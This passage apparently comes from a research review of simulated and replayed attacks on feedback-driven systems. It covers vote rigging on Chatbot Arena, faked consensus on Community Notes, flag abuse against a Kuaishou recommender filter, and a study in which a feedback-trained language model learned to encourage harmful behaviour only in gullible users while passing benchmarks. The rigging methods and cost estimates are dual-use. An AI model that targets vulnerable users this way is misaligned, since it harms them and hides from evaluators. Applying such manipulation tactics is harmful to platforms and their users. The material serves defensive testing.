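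Honest users are less reliable than the simulated helpers in SafetyMix, which never make mistakes. Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 44% of the replies that users had reported as inappropriate in ordinary conversations. Crowdworkers can be wrong too, and people often disagree about what is inappropriate. Even so, honest users will often disagree with the model that a filter uses to decide whom to delete, so simulated helpers should make mistakes at a realistic rate.

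Xu and colleagues used per-user filtering when they trained a reward model on these ratings. With about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, filtering raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training instead on about 23,000 labels from paid crowdworkers improved accuracy much more, to 88.8%, and combining those labels with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker labels, because the test answers also came from crowdworkers.

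Adding the public's ratings also made the reward model worse at telling safe messages from unsafe ones, which the headline figure doesn't show. On a separate test of this ability, accuracy fell from 90.4% with crowdworker labels alone to 87.6% with both sources. Meta had to add dedicated safety data to raise it above 98%. Nobody can tell how much of the drop hostile users caused, because the true labels that made SafetyMix informative were missing again.

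### What two per cent of users can teach a model

SafetyMix trains a small classifier, while newer systems use feedback to change how a language model behaves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated such a system in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In most of their scenarios, another copy of the model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues took the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the model on both. They then repeated the procedure with new conversations from the updated model.

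In one scenario, users asked for help with problems such as drinking, theft or anger. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The others preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with a short profile listing character traits that suggested either a gullible or an independent person.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two almost identical requests from a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper, one from an independent version of him and one from a gullible version. The model offered to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but advised the gullible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

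These users are victims rather than attackers, and they aren't working together. But the result is relevant to hostile campaigns because it shows how much influence a small group can gain when the update rule selects extreme ratings. The algorithm, as Williams and colleagues write it, takes the top sixteenth (6.25%) of the whole pool of conversations as good examples. If every conversation with a gameable user were selected, 2% of the users would supply 32% of those examples. A hostile group could aim for the same effect by always giving top ratings to the replies it wants. Testers should therefore calculate the poisoning rate both before and after selection.

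The experiment also suggests that a campaign whose members are easy to recognise might mostly change how the model treats those members, since the model treated the other 98% of users normally. To reach other people, the attackers would have to resemble them. The shared trait doesn't seem to have to be meaningful. In a follow-up with 50% gameable users, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the people who liked red. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by giving the hostile accounts profile details that the intended victims share. Williams and colleagues mention malicious feedback as one possible source of bad ratings, but did not simulate it.

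Ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were the same before and after training with 2% gameable users. Reading random conversations would be better, but if the model behaves badly only with 2% of users, a tester who reads 100 conversations still has a 13% chance of missing the bad behavior. Testers need to compare the model's behavior across groups of users, including groups that look unimportant.

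### Bots on the real platform

A simulation can misrepresent the system as well as its users. Facebook tried to avoid the first problem by building WW, which Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe in *WES* as a scaled-down version of the social network. Its bots send friend requests and messages through the same back-end code that real users rely on, which runs to hundreds of millions of lines. An isolation layer keeps the bots away from real people.

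In one use, a bot plays a scammer and learns by trial and error, with a reward for finding suitable targets. The targets are simpler bots that follow fixed rules. The bots act on the platform through a layer of adjustable restrictions, such as limits on how often an account may act. Engineers can see how a new restriction affects the scammers before building it into the product. They also have to check that it doesn't hinder ordinary users. Some restrictions, such as hiding likely victims from strangers, work without detecting scammers.

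Ahlgren and colleagues separate "platform realism", which WW has by design, from "end user realism", which is much harder to achieve. Some tests need little end user realism. Bots that only messaged each other revealed certain faults in Facebook Messenger through a drop in the number of messages sent. Tests of harmful behaviour need believable attackers and believable reactions from their targets, and Ahlgren and colleagues list both as open problems. They keep the details of Facebook's defences against scammers secret and don't report how well any of them worked. WW's scammer bots looked for victims rather than submitting false feedback, although a similar simulation could include bots that file false reports.

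Academic researchers can't run Facebook's code, so they build smaller systems of their own. Most simulated attacks on recommenders have used independent fake users rather than coordinated groups, according to *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026). In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulate coordinated accounts over 30 rounds. In each round, these accounts interact with the items they want to promote, the recommender updates and gives the honest users lists of ten items, and the honest users' reactions feed into the next update. Li and colleagues pair each attacked run with a run without the attack that has the same users, items, recommender and random seed. They then compare the promoted items' share of honest users' recommendations in the two runs.

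The campaign increased that share by 47 percentage points with listening data from the music service LastFM and a recommender that ranks by popularity. With news data and the same kind of recommender, the increase was only 2.6 points. With a recommender that chose items at random, there was almost no increase, as expected, because it does not use feedback.

Li and colleagues also tested a recommender that learns from the network of connections between users and films. Hostile profiles had almost no effect up to an injection rate of 15%, and a tiny one at 20%. At 25%, promoted films gained about 3.5 percentage points. The hostile accounts also had to interact with popular films, because those that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect. Li and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a general threshold. In their tests on a smaller set of film ratings, an injection rate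 of 20% was enough to get the promoted film into the top 20 in 97% of cases.

On that smaller set, the usual measure of ranking quality for honest users fell only from 0.0293 to 0.0283 under attack, which is within the variation between runs. A developer who watched only this measure would not have noticed that the promoted film was reaching nearly everyone. At an injection rate of 5%, the film rose by about 1,250 places without entering anybody's top 20, so a test that measured only the change in rank would have raised a false alarm.

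Li and colleagues say that their simulated honest users are not calibrated to real people. When they replaced the simulated reactions to news with a model of clicks fitted to real data, the campaign's gain rose from 8.5 to 10.2 percentage points. The attack worked in both cases, but changing the assumption about how honest users behave raised its estimated gain by about a fifth.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

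Language models can make simulated users less mechanical because they can write messages and explain their ratings. Recommender researchers have used them since the RecAgent framework appeared in 2023, according to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025). Using language models is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers, but recent comparisons suggest that they are poor substitutes for real people.

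Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers who wanted an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They also had 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and four models trained specifically to act like people all scored below the best general models.

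The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to each other. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would complain. They also gave higher ratings than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also found that the simulators did not reproduce the variety of human behaviour.

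If the simulated honest users are all polite and consistent, a stress test is likely to make the defences look too good, because hostile users stand out and a filter can find them with few false alarms. Real honest users complain, contradict themselves and press the wrong button, so the same filter would either miss more attackers or exclude more honest users. Language models also tend to cooperate, which may make the attacks they simulate too weak. Before using simulated users, a developer should compare their ratings with those of real users, including how often users within each group disagree.

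### The tester invents the attackers

Even with better models of honest people, the tester would have to decide what the hostile ones do. SafetyMix shows how much depends on this choice. If Ju and colleagues had left out gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages and call them safe, the combined filter would have been the best, or joint best, against every remaining type. A developer who read those results might have installed it and made the system more vulnerable to gaslight trolls. Microsoft's tests of Tay had a similar gap.

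Simulations are better at showing that a defence fails than that it works. If one simulated attacker beats a filter, that proves the filter has a hole, even if the attacker is crude, provided that a real group could do the same with the accounts and knowledge it is likely to have. If twenty simulated attackers fail, that is little evidence that a different one would fail too.

Developers can make their choice of simulated attackers less arbitrary. They can copy attacks from the record, such as spammers' false reports. They can ask people who haven't seen the defence to design some of the attackers, and keep those attackers out of the tests used to tune it. They can also use software to search for attacks, as Facebook did with its scammer bots, and this may turn up tactics that no engineer thought of. But an engineer still has to write the reward, so the bots will search only for the kind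 of success that the engineer had in mind. Attackers who adapt to the defence are even harder to represent with a fixed list of types.

A developer with records of how real people voted can use those votes unchanged for the honest users and simulate only the hostile users.

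## Replaying a campaign on recorded votes

In a replay test, a developer adds simulated hostile votes to a record of real ones and recalculates the result, without changing the live system. The method suits systems that keep every vote and have an update rule that takes little computation to rerun. Public rankings of language models meet both conditions, so researchers have replayed many campaigns on them.

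### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated rigging campaigns using about 1.7 million recorded votes on 129 models. They used 90% of the votes as the voting history before the attack and the rest as other people's votes during it.

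The site calculates its ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. If A and B are the scores of two competitors, the chance that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles, whether the scores are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,300 and 1,200. A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Developers commonly fit reward models with the same formula, except that a neural network calculates each score from the text of a response. In preference tuning, a false vote can therefore also change the scores of responses that nobody voted on.

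### Helping a model by voting on others

An attacker who wants to promote one model can wait for battles that include it and always vote for it. If the site picks all 129 models equally often, each appears in only about 1.6% of battles, so the wait is long. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, replayed this attack for models near the top and bottom of the ranking. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, even if no vote follows. Raising one of these models by one place took 126 to 1,236 votes, but 10,000 to 60,000 interactions.

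Min and colleagues realised that the attacker can also use the other 98% of battles, because a model rises in the ranking when the ones above it fall. This is easiest to see in Elo, the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena used at first. After each battle, a model's rating changes by the step size times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one. Suppose the target has 1,000 points, the model above it has 1,004, and the step size is 8. If the model above loses to another model with 1,004 points, its expected result was 0.5, so it loses 8 × 0.5 = 4 points and drops level with the target, which took no part in the battle.

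A single vote has far less effect on a Bradley–Terry fit to millions of votes, because the fit gives old votes the same weight as new ones. For a model with 20,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, one more loss lowers its score by roughly 0.02 points if the other scores stay fixed. Lowering it by four points would take about 230 losses. The fit also links all the scores, so the target's score depends partly on its past opponents' current scores.

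### How many places the attack gained

In their main experiment, Min and colleagues set conditions that strongly favored the attacker. The attacker saw the names of the models in each battle, had the full voting record, and knew how often the site picked each model, and nobody else voted during the attack. The table shows the average number of places six target models gained.

| Battles the attacker took part in | Ordinary votes instead of an attack | Attacker votes only in the target's battles | Attacker votes in every battle |
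|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues write that an attacker who uses every battle can improve a ranking with only hundreds of votes, but in the table the first 5,000 votes gained five places. That is an average of 1,000 votes per place, although an individual place may have taken fewer.

The six targets, which started in 92nd place on average, were also easier to move than most. When Min and colleagues repeated the attack on 22 models that included many of the leaders, the average gain was only about two places, and the version of the attack that used the full voting record failed to move five of the 22. If these runs also used 20,000 votes, each place gained took about 10,000 votes.

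In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) replayed similar attacks on a smaller set of votes and found a likely reason for such differences. The number of competitors within 50 points above a model best predicted how far it could rise. A model just below a dense group can pass several rivals with a tiny gain in score, so testers should report the change in score as well as the change in rank.

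The table counts battles, which makes voting in every battle look more efficient than it would if the table counted votes. An attacker who votes only for the target abstains from battles without it. The target appears in about 310 of 20,000 battles, so this attacker gained five places with roughly 310 votes. An attacker who voted in every battle gained the same five places in 5,000 battles, a quarter as many, but cast 5,000 votes, about sixteen times as many. The poisoning rate, measured against the 1.53 million historical votes, was about 0.02% for the first attacker and 0.3% for the second. A limit on prompts per account hinders the first attacker more, while the second leaves many more suspicious votes for a filter to find.

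### What the attacker has to know

On the real site the models are anonymous until the user votes, so an attacker must recognise them by their answers. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who chose suitable prompts could use simple statistics about word use to tell a target model from the others with more than 95% accuracy. Telling all the models apart is harder. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to do this for 25 models, and it was right about 79% of the time on unseen prompts.

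They also tested how much mistaken identities would weaken the attack. When they hid the names in half of the battles, 20,000 votes gained four places with the strategy that uses the full voting record and six with a simpler one that uses only the published scores. Both strategies gained ten places when all the names were visible. The simpler strategy held up better, probably because it doesn't build on its own earlier mistakes.

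In another test, the target never appeared in a battle during the attack. Attackers who supported only the target gained nothing, but those who voted on other models still raised it five or six places. This is the clearest evidence that votes on other models matter.

Honest votes during the attack made little difference. Adding 100,000 of the votes that Min and colleagues had set aside reduced the attacker's gain by about one place on average, and by two with the strategy that uses only the published scores. This may understate the effect of honest votes in a real attack. The people who cast the set-aside votes had not seen the altered ranking and had no reason to correct it, so their votes mostly repeated the pattern in the voting history.

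Min and colleagues ran a more realistic test that combined anonymous models, honest votes and an unknown sampling rule, and used their classifier to identify the models. The strategy that needs only the published scores raised four target models by about three places on average, and the one with the full record raised them by about five. But this test used only 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes, so one hostile vote was about 70 times as large a share of the votes as it would be in the full record. The results are therefore better evidence about new or specialised rankings than about the main one.

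### Smaller rankings and honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues used a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, similar in size to LMArena's rankings for coding and search. With at most 10,000 added votes, they moved some models up as many as 20 places. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000 votes.

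Attackers can also raise a model's rank with honest votes. They ask questions only in an area where the model does well, then vote for whichever answer is better. In the replay, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place when Fleisig and colleagues added battles in Hungarian. A filter that looks for false votes can't detect this, because every vote may be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by topic or language and giving each group equal weight, so that adding questions to one group doesn't increase its influence on the ranking.

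The gain from this attack may be overstated. Fleisig and colleagues created the extra votes by copying recorded battles, and they included languages with as few as 20 battles. If a model did well in 20 battles by luck, thousands of copies would preserve its inflated win rate, whereas votes on new questions would soon correct it.

A tester can also measure how fragile a ranking is before designing an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a way to look for a small set of real votes whose removal would change which models are in the top places. The tester uses an approximation to pick out the most influential votes, removes them, refits the scores and checks the order. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* also covers added and reversed votes. If removing a few votes changes the leader, the lead was narrow, and a small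 campaign could probably overturn it. An unsuccessful search is less conclusive, since the approximation may have missed the right votes.

### Defences that cost the attacker something

Min and colleagues tested three defences in their replay. The simplest suspends users who repeat the same choice too many times in a row and discards their next 200 votes. Even with a limit of 100 repetitions, it cut an attacker's gain by 80% when the attacker voted for the target and abstained in all other battles. An attacker can avoid it by voting randomly in those other battles.

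The next defence tests whether a user's votes are plausible for an honest person. It exposed attackers who voted at random in battles without the target, and those who used the full voting record to manipulate every battle. But when the second group cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and they lost less than 15% of their gain. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the test, found that attackers could also hide by following the public ranking whenever the target was absent. They suggest publishing slightly altered scores, which would expose attackers who copy them. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

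The remaining defence discards individual votes that contradict the historical win rates. With the cut-off at 70%, it ignores any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. A serious drawback is that the filter also discards honest votes. If one model normally wins 75% of its battles against another, the filter would discard the quarter of honest votes that favour the weaker model. It would also make it hard for users to correct a score that was wrong from the start.

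Correcting for bias in honest votes can also create weaknesses. One version of Chatbot Arena's ranking adjusts for answer length because people tend to prefer longer answers. In the small replay with 25 models, the attack usually gained less against this version, but it raised Vicuna-7B by up to 13 places instead of nine. Developers should rerun the attacks after changing the scoring formula, even if the change is unrelated to security.

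Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding the price of the accounts, the price of each action and the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target. Without defences, they put the total at about $440. Rejecting repeated prompts would force the attacker to prepare a new one for every interaction, at about $2.20 each. In their replay, the second-placed model needed 45,000 interactions to reach first place, which would cost about $99,000 at that rate. This estimate assumes the attacker must train a new detector for each prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on unfamiliar prompts, so an attacker with a similar classifier could avoid most of that expense.

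The two replays didn't have to get past Chatbot Arena's security, so they estimate what hostile votes would do once the site had accepted them, not how many an attacker could get accepted. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its team told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

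### Ten ratings on Community Notes

Community Notes is harder to manipulate by sheer numbers because a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X (2026) tested whether a small group could fake that support, using Community Notes' public record of 126.9 million ratings and 1.85 million notes.

The algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

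predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions usually correspond to political leaning. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their support, and the helpfulness score stays low. If people on both sides like it, the positions can't explain the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. X's algorithm normally publishes a note only if its score is above 0.40.

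The algorithm infers a rater's position from past ratings, which an attacker can choose. In the simulation, 100 hostile accounts each rated 100 existing notes to imitate a person with a particular leaning. The algorithm placed the accounts at positions from −0.4 to 0.4. Accounts spread out like this can then all support the same note and look like a broad coalition.

Selvam and colleagues next calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes above the threshold. Among notes with a helpfulness score below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings if the hostile raters could take any position from −1 to 1. The figure fell to 7.0% when the raters were limited to the narrower range that the simulated accounts had reached. Notes already close to publication were much easier to promote, while none of the notes with scores below −0.05 could be lifted with fewer than ten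 ratings.

The coordinated campaign that Truong and colleagues simulated needed about 20% of all raters, whereas ten accounts are less than 0.001% of the more than one million people who have rated notes. But the campaigns have different goals. Suppressing a whole category of notes requires hostile ratings on thousands of them, while promoting a single note may take only a few well-placed ratings. A tester who reports only the share of hostile accounts would miss the danger of a few accounts promoting a single note.

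Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line to their ratings, with position on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at position zero as the helpfulness score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note sits near −0.5 and likes it. A new rater at −1 who dislikes it pulls the left end of the line down, which tilts the line up to the right and raises its height at zero. A filter that looks only for suspicious praise would miss this rating.

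By the paper's estimate, promoting one note would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for the ten phone plans needed to verify the accounts. This seems too low for a first attempt, since it leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their positions. At 100 ratings per account and the paper's price of five cents each, those ratings would add $50. Later notes would cost less because the attacker could reuse the accounts.

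Reusing the same accounts makes the group easier to detect with X's check for correlated ratings. X also recalculates scores without its most active raters. Another rule requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts with prepared positions can supply them. The replay tested the core scoring formula without these safeguards, so it does not show that 10.7% of weaker notes could be published on X.

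After finding the weakness, the team added a defence that compares a note's overall score with its score among raters whom X asked for an opinion. If the two differ too much, X does not publish the note as helpful. An attacker would therefore need enough accounts for X to ask some of them. If X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many, and the estimated cost would rise from $30 to about $3,000. This estimate comes from the cost model and was not measured against attackers.

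### Recorded people do not react

Once a note appears in public, more people see it and rate it. Selvam and colleagues point out that a poor note can then lose its "helpful" status, so the attacker may have to keep adding ratings. Their replay stops when the note crosses the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the note would stay up for ten minutes or a week. That difference matters a great deal for a false claim about breaking news.

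The platform's staff don't react during a replay either. On a real site they might notice a sudden rise in new accounts, tighten a limit or remove votes by hand, so a replay can exaggerate what a campaign would achieve. It can also underestimate the danger, since what honest users see on a real site may influence their votes. For instance, they may favor a model when they are unsure because it ranks highly.

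Testers usually treat all the recorded votes as honest, although some may come from earlier campaigns that nobody noticed. A filter that learns normal behaviour from those votes could then accept new attacks that resemble the old ones. Testers can check for this by repeating the replay on records from different periods, or after removing groups of accounts that vote alike.

Old votes are a reasonable substitute for new ones on Chatbot Arena because the site picks the models for each battle nearly at random, regardless of their ranking. Recorded reactions are less useful for testing a recommender, because it decides what people see and can react to. If a campaign changes the recommendations, the records won't show how honest users would have reacted to items they were never shown.

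## Replaying a campaign on a recommender's "Not Interested" button

Recorded data are more useful for testing a recommender if the attack changes only how strictly the system filters its recommendations. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) replayed such an attack in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. In what they call a pre-deployment audit, they measured how much damage a small group could do by misusing the "Not Interested" button. They designed the filter themselves for research, so the results don't show how Kuaishou's own recommender would cope with the attack.

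### How the filter sets its threshold

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) designed the filter in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* because platforms often respond poorly to negative feedback. About 8% of the Kuaishou users they studied saw a video again after reporting it. The filter keeps the expected share of unwanted videos in a user's recommendations below a chosen limit, α. A video counts as unwanted if the user flags it.

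One model scores every video by how likely the user is to accept it. A filter removes videos that score below a threshold, λ, and another model ranks the rest. The developer sets λ using past data from a sample of users, called calibration users. For each possible threshold, the developer calculates the share of each calibration user's recommendations that the user had flagged, then averages these shares to get the measured risk.

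The developer then chooses a threshold by a method called conformal risk control. With *n* calibration users, the rule is to pick the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × measured risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose there are 999 calibration users, α is 0.05, and the measured risk at some threshold is 0.045. The left side is 0.999 × 0.045 + 0.001, or about 0.046, so the threshold passes. The extra 0.001 is a safety margin that, in effect, counts the next user as a thousandth person who flags everything. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that under this rule the next user's expected risk cannot exceed α, however bad the scoring model is.

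The proof requires the next user to be exchangeable with the calibration users, which roughly means they all come from the same population and their order carries no information. It also requires that a stricter threshold never increases anyone's risk. The guarantee covers only the average, so some users may still see far more unwanted videos than others.

A strict filter can leave too few videos to recommend. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already been shown and did not flag. The guarantee failed when these included videos the user had skipped, because people flagged some of them the second time they were shown. Leaving out the skipped videos restored the guarantee.

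### How a few attackers use up the limit

Suppose that ten of the 999 calibration users make every video shown to them count as unwanted, while the other 989 still have an average risk of 0.045. The rule's value becomes (989 × 0.045 + 10 + 1)/1,000, or 0.0555, which is above the limit of 0.05, so the system must filter more strictly. As long as the attackers' risk stays at 100%, they account for 0.01 of the limit, and the honest users' average risk has to fall to about 0.04.

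This is an extreme illustration. In the audit, attackers flagged at most 10% of the videos they saw, because De Toni and colleagues expected a platform to detect and remove anyone who flagged many more. If 1% of users flag 10% of their videos, they use up only 0.001 of the limit.

Even that matters, because honest users flag so few recommendations. Suppose they flag 0.2%, and the developer wants to cut this by a quarter, to 0.15%. The attackers add 0.1 percentage points, which leaves about 0.05% for everyone else. Even without the safety margin, the filter must now remove three quarters of honest users' unwanted videos instead of a quarter.

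The Kuaishou data cover one month in 2022. Among the users who flagged at least one video, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 and 96% fewer than one in 100. The analysis leaves out the 71% of users who flagged nothing. If a platform included them in its calibration, the average flagging rate among honest users would be lower, and attackers who made up 1% of the sample would use a larger part of the limit.

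### Which videos to flag

De Toni and colleagues turned a small share of the roughly 4,000 calibration users into attackers, starting with about four people (0.1%). They tested groups that flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw.

The best videos to flag are the ones that the scoring model rates safest. The filter removes these last, so the attackers' flags keep counting as the threshold rises. This strategy, LowRisk, requires the system's internal scores, which users can't see. De Toni and colleagues suggest that an organised group might approximate them with known techniques for copying a recommender's model. They also tried strategies that anyone could use, in which the attackers flagged the most-liked videos, the highest-ranked ones, all videos with a certain tag, or random ones.

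The audit measured the damage to the top 20 videos using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard score for the quality of a ranked list. In its simplest form, a relevant item in position *i* scores 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, so first place scores 1 point, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. Dividing the list's total by the total for the best possible order gives an nDCG between 0 and 1. For example, if a user would enjoy two videos and they are in second and fourth place, the list scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 points. The best order would score 1.63, so the nDCG is 0.65.

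About 40 people, 1% of users, lowered nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. The formula subtracts one score from the other, so the 20% appears to mean a drop of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1 rather than a fifth of the original score. For a user with one relevant video, a drop that size is like moving the video from third place to ninth.

LowRisk did the most damage, far more than the more realistic strategies. When about eight attackers flagged 10% of their videos, LowRisk lowered nDCG by roughly 0.10 and recall, the share of relevant videos that reached the top 20, by about 0.60. Flagging the most-liked videos instead lowered nDCG by only 0.02 and recall by about 0.10. Attackers who didn't know the internal scores and flagged only one video in 1,000 did little damage.

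The figure of 40 people applies only to the calibration sample. To get 40 accounts into a random sample of 4,000, an attacker must control about 1% of the users from whom the developer draws it. If Kuaishou sampled from the 29% of its 300 million daily users who had flagged something, the attacker would need about 870,000 accounts. On a small platform that calibrates on all of its 4,000 users, 40 accounts would be enough.

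### The guarantee holds while the service gets worse

The safety guarantee held in these tests, and honest users saw fewer unwanted videos than the developer had promised. The filter achieved this by replacing new videos with ones the user had already seen, which made up as much as 80% of recommendations under the LowRisk attack.

A test that checks only whether the risk stays below α would therefore pass, and its results would look better than before the attack. The guarantee limits how many unwanted videos people see but does not require the remaining videos to be good. A tester also has to measure ranking quality and repetition, with and without the attackers.

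The drop in nDCG may overstate how much users would mind the repeats. The 2025 experiments ranked a repeated video by how long the user had watched it the first time, and De Toni and colleagues warn that this may misjudge interest in a second viewing. In the Kuaishou data, people watched unreported videos for 2.7 seconds on average the first time and 10.5 seconds the second time. But repeats made up only 2.6% of the videos watched, so they are a poor guide to how people would feel about a feed with 80% repeats.

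Some users might press "Not Interested" because they are tired of repeats. The system would count those clicks as signs of unwanted content, filter more strictly and show even more repeats. De Toni and colleagues warn of this loop, but an offline replay cannot show whether it would develop.

Attackers could also try to weaken the filter by never flagging anything, but under the rule this would probably be much harder. If 1% of the calibration users are silent accounts, the honest users' expected risk can rise from the limit of 0.05 to at most about 0.0505. To double that risk to 0.1, the attackers would need half of all the accounts. Silence has less effect than flags because honest users' risk is already close to zero, so a silent account barely differs from an ordinary one.

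### Why the attackers could not pick a target

De Toni and colleagues also tested whether attackers could hide a particular kind of video. One group flagged every video with a chosen tag, and another flagged about the same number of videos at random. Honest users' exposure to the tagged videos fell by a similar amount in both cases.

The flags only change the threshold, which applies to all videos, and the scoring model decides which videos fall below it. In the Community Notes simulation by Truong and colleagues, by contrast, each rating affected a particular note's score, so coordinated raters could suppress notes from one side.

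This protection depends on keeping the flags out of the scoring model. The audit used a pretrained model that does not learn from negative feedback, but the 2025 paper also tested scoring models that do. If a developer retrained one of those on the attackers' flags, it might learn to score the tagged videos lower, which would let the attackers suppress them.

A stricter filter can also hurt one group of videos more than another, even when nobody targets that group. De Toni and colleagues compared two groups that users flagged equally often, about 0.2% of the time. With no attackers and a target of halving unwanted content, one group lost nearly 30% of its exposure while the other's stayed fairly stable. The scoring model had rated the videos in the group that lost exposure as slightly riskier. Someone who wanted to hide those videos could make the filter stricter for everything.

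### A separate threshold for each user

The proposed repair calculates a separate threshold for each user from that user's own history, so an attacker's flags change only the attacker's recommendations. De Toni and colleagues compared this with the shared threshold while 1% of users carried out the LowRisk attack. Personal thresholds raised nDCG for honest users by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4, and reduced repeated videos by about 99%. The filter removed or replaced only about 1.5 videos per list on average and still met the limit on unwanted content.

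Some of this improvement is probably unrelated to the attack. The 2025 experiments had already shown that honest people who report a lot make the shared threshold stricter than others need, and personal thresholds remove that effect too. But the benefit grew with the strength of the attack, so at least part of it came from isolating the attackers.

The main drawback is that each user needs enough data. The safety margin is still 1/(*n* + 1), but *n* is now the number of records from one person. Even if the person has never flagged anything, the rule needs at least 19 records for a limit of 5%, and 666 for the limit of 0.15% in the earlier example. If no threshold satisfies the rule, conformal risk control uses the strictest one, so a new user would get a feed with almost everything filtered out.

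De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance or one borrowed from their friends or from people who behave similarly. Borrowing could let attackers back in, because hostile accounts could befriend or imitate newcomers. Using personal thresholds also assumes that a person's tastes stay stable. The audit doesn't measure the resources needed to store and update hundreds of millions of thresholds.

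The evidence for both the attack and the repair comes from one dataset. De Toni and colleagues know of no other public data with realistic "Not Interested" clicks, though the EU's Digital Services Act may help vetted researchers obtain more.

### Older attacks with fake profiles

Researchers have studied hostile feedback to recommenders for at least two decades, mostly as "shilling" attacks, in which somebody creates fake users whose ratings promote an item (a push attack) or demote it (a nuke attack). *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) describes two simple kinds of fake user, citing work from 2006. A RandomBot rates other items at random, while an AverageBot gives them ratings close to their real averages, which makes it look more like an ordinary user.

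*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) divides a fake profile into the target item, "filler" items that hide the attack, and "selected" items that give the profile certain characteristics. For example, to reach people who like horror films, the attacker might select popular horror films. Newer attacks use language models to simulate the fake users, and *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) includes written reviews as well as numerical ratings in the data that an attacker can fake.

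These attacks also happen outside the laboratory. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) mentions successful experiments on YouTube, Amazon and Yelp, and reports from Sony, Amazon and eBay of real attacks. The number of fake profiles needed varies greatly. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites work in which one was enough.

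Testers usually measure an attack's effect on the target item, such as the change in its predicted rating, its rank, or the number of users who have it in their top recommendations. None of these measures would detect the "Not Interested" attack, because the attackers don't promote anything and the damage is spread over everyone's lists. Average ranking quality revealed the damage in the Kuaishou replay, but it can miss a successful push attack, as the film tests by Li and colleagues showed.

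Li and colleagues also divide a campaign's extra exposure by the number of interactions it used. This helps compare campaigns of different sizes, but a small denominator can make the result look dramatic. De Toni and colleagues divide the loss of quality by the attackers' share of users, so a loss of 0.6 in recall caused by 0.2% of users becomes 300. A developer also needs to see the original loss.

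### When fans coordinate

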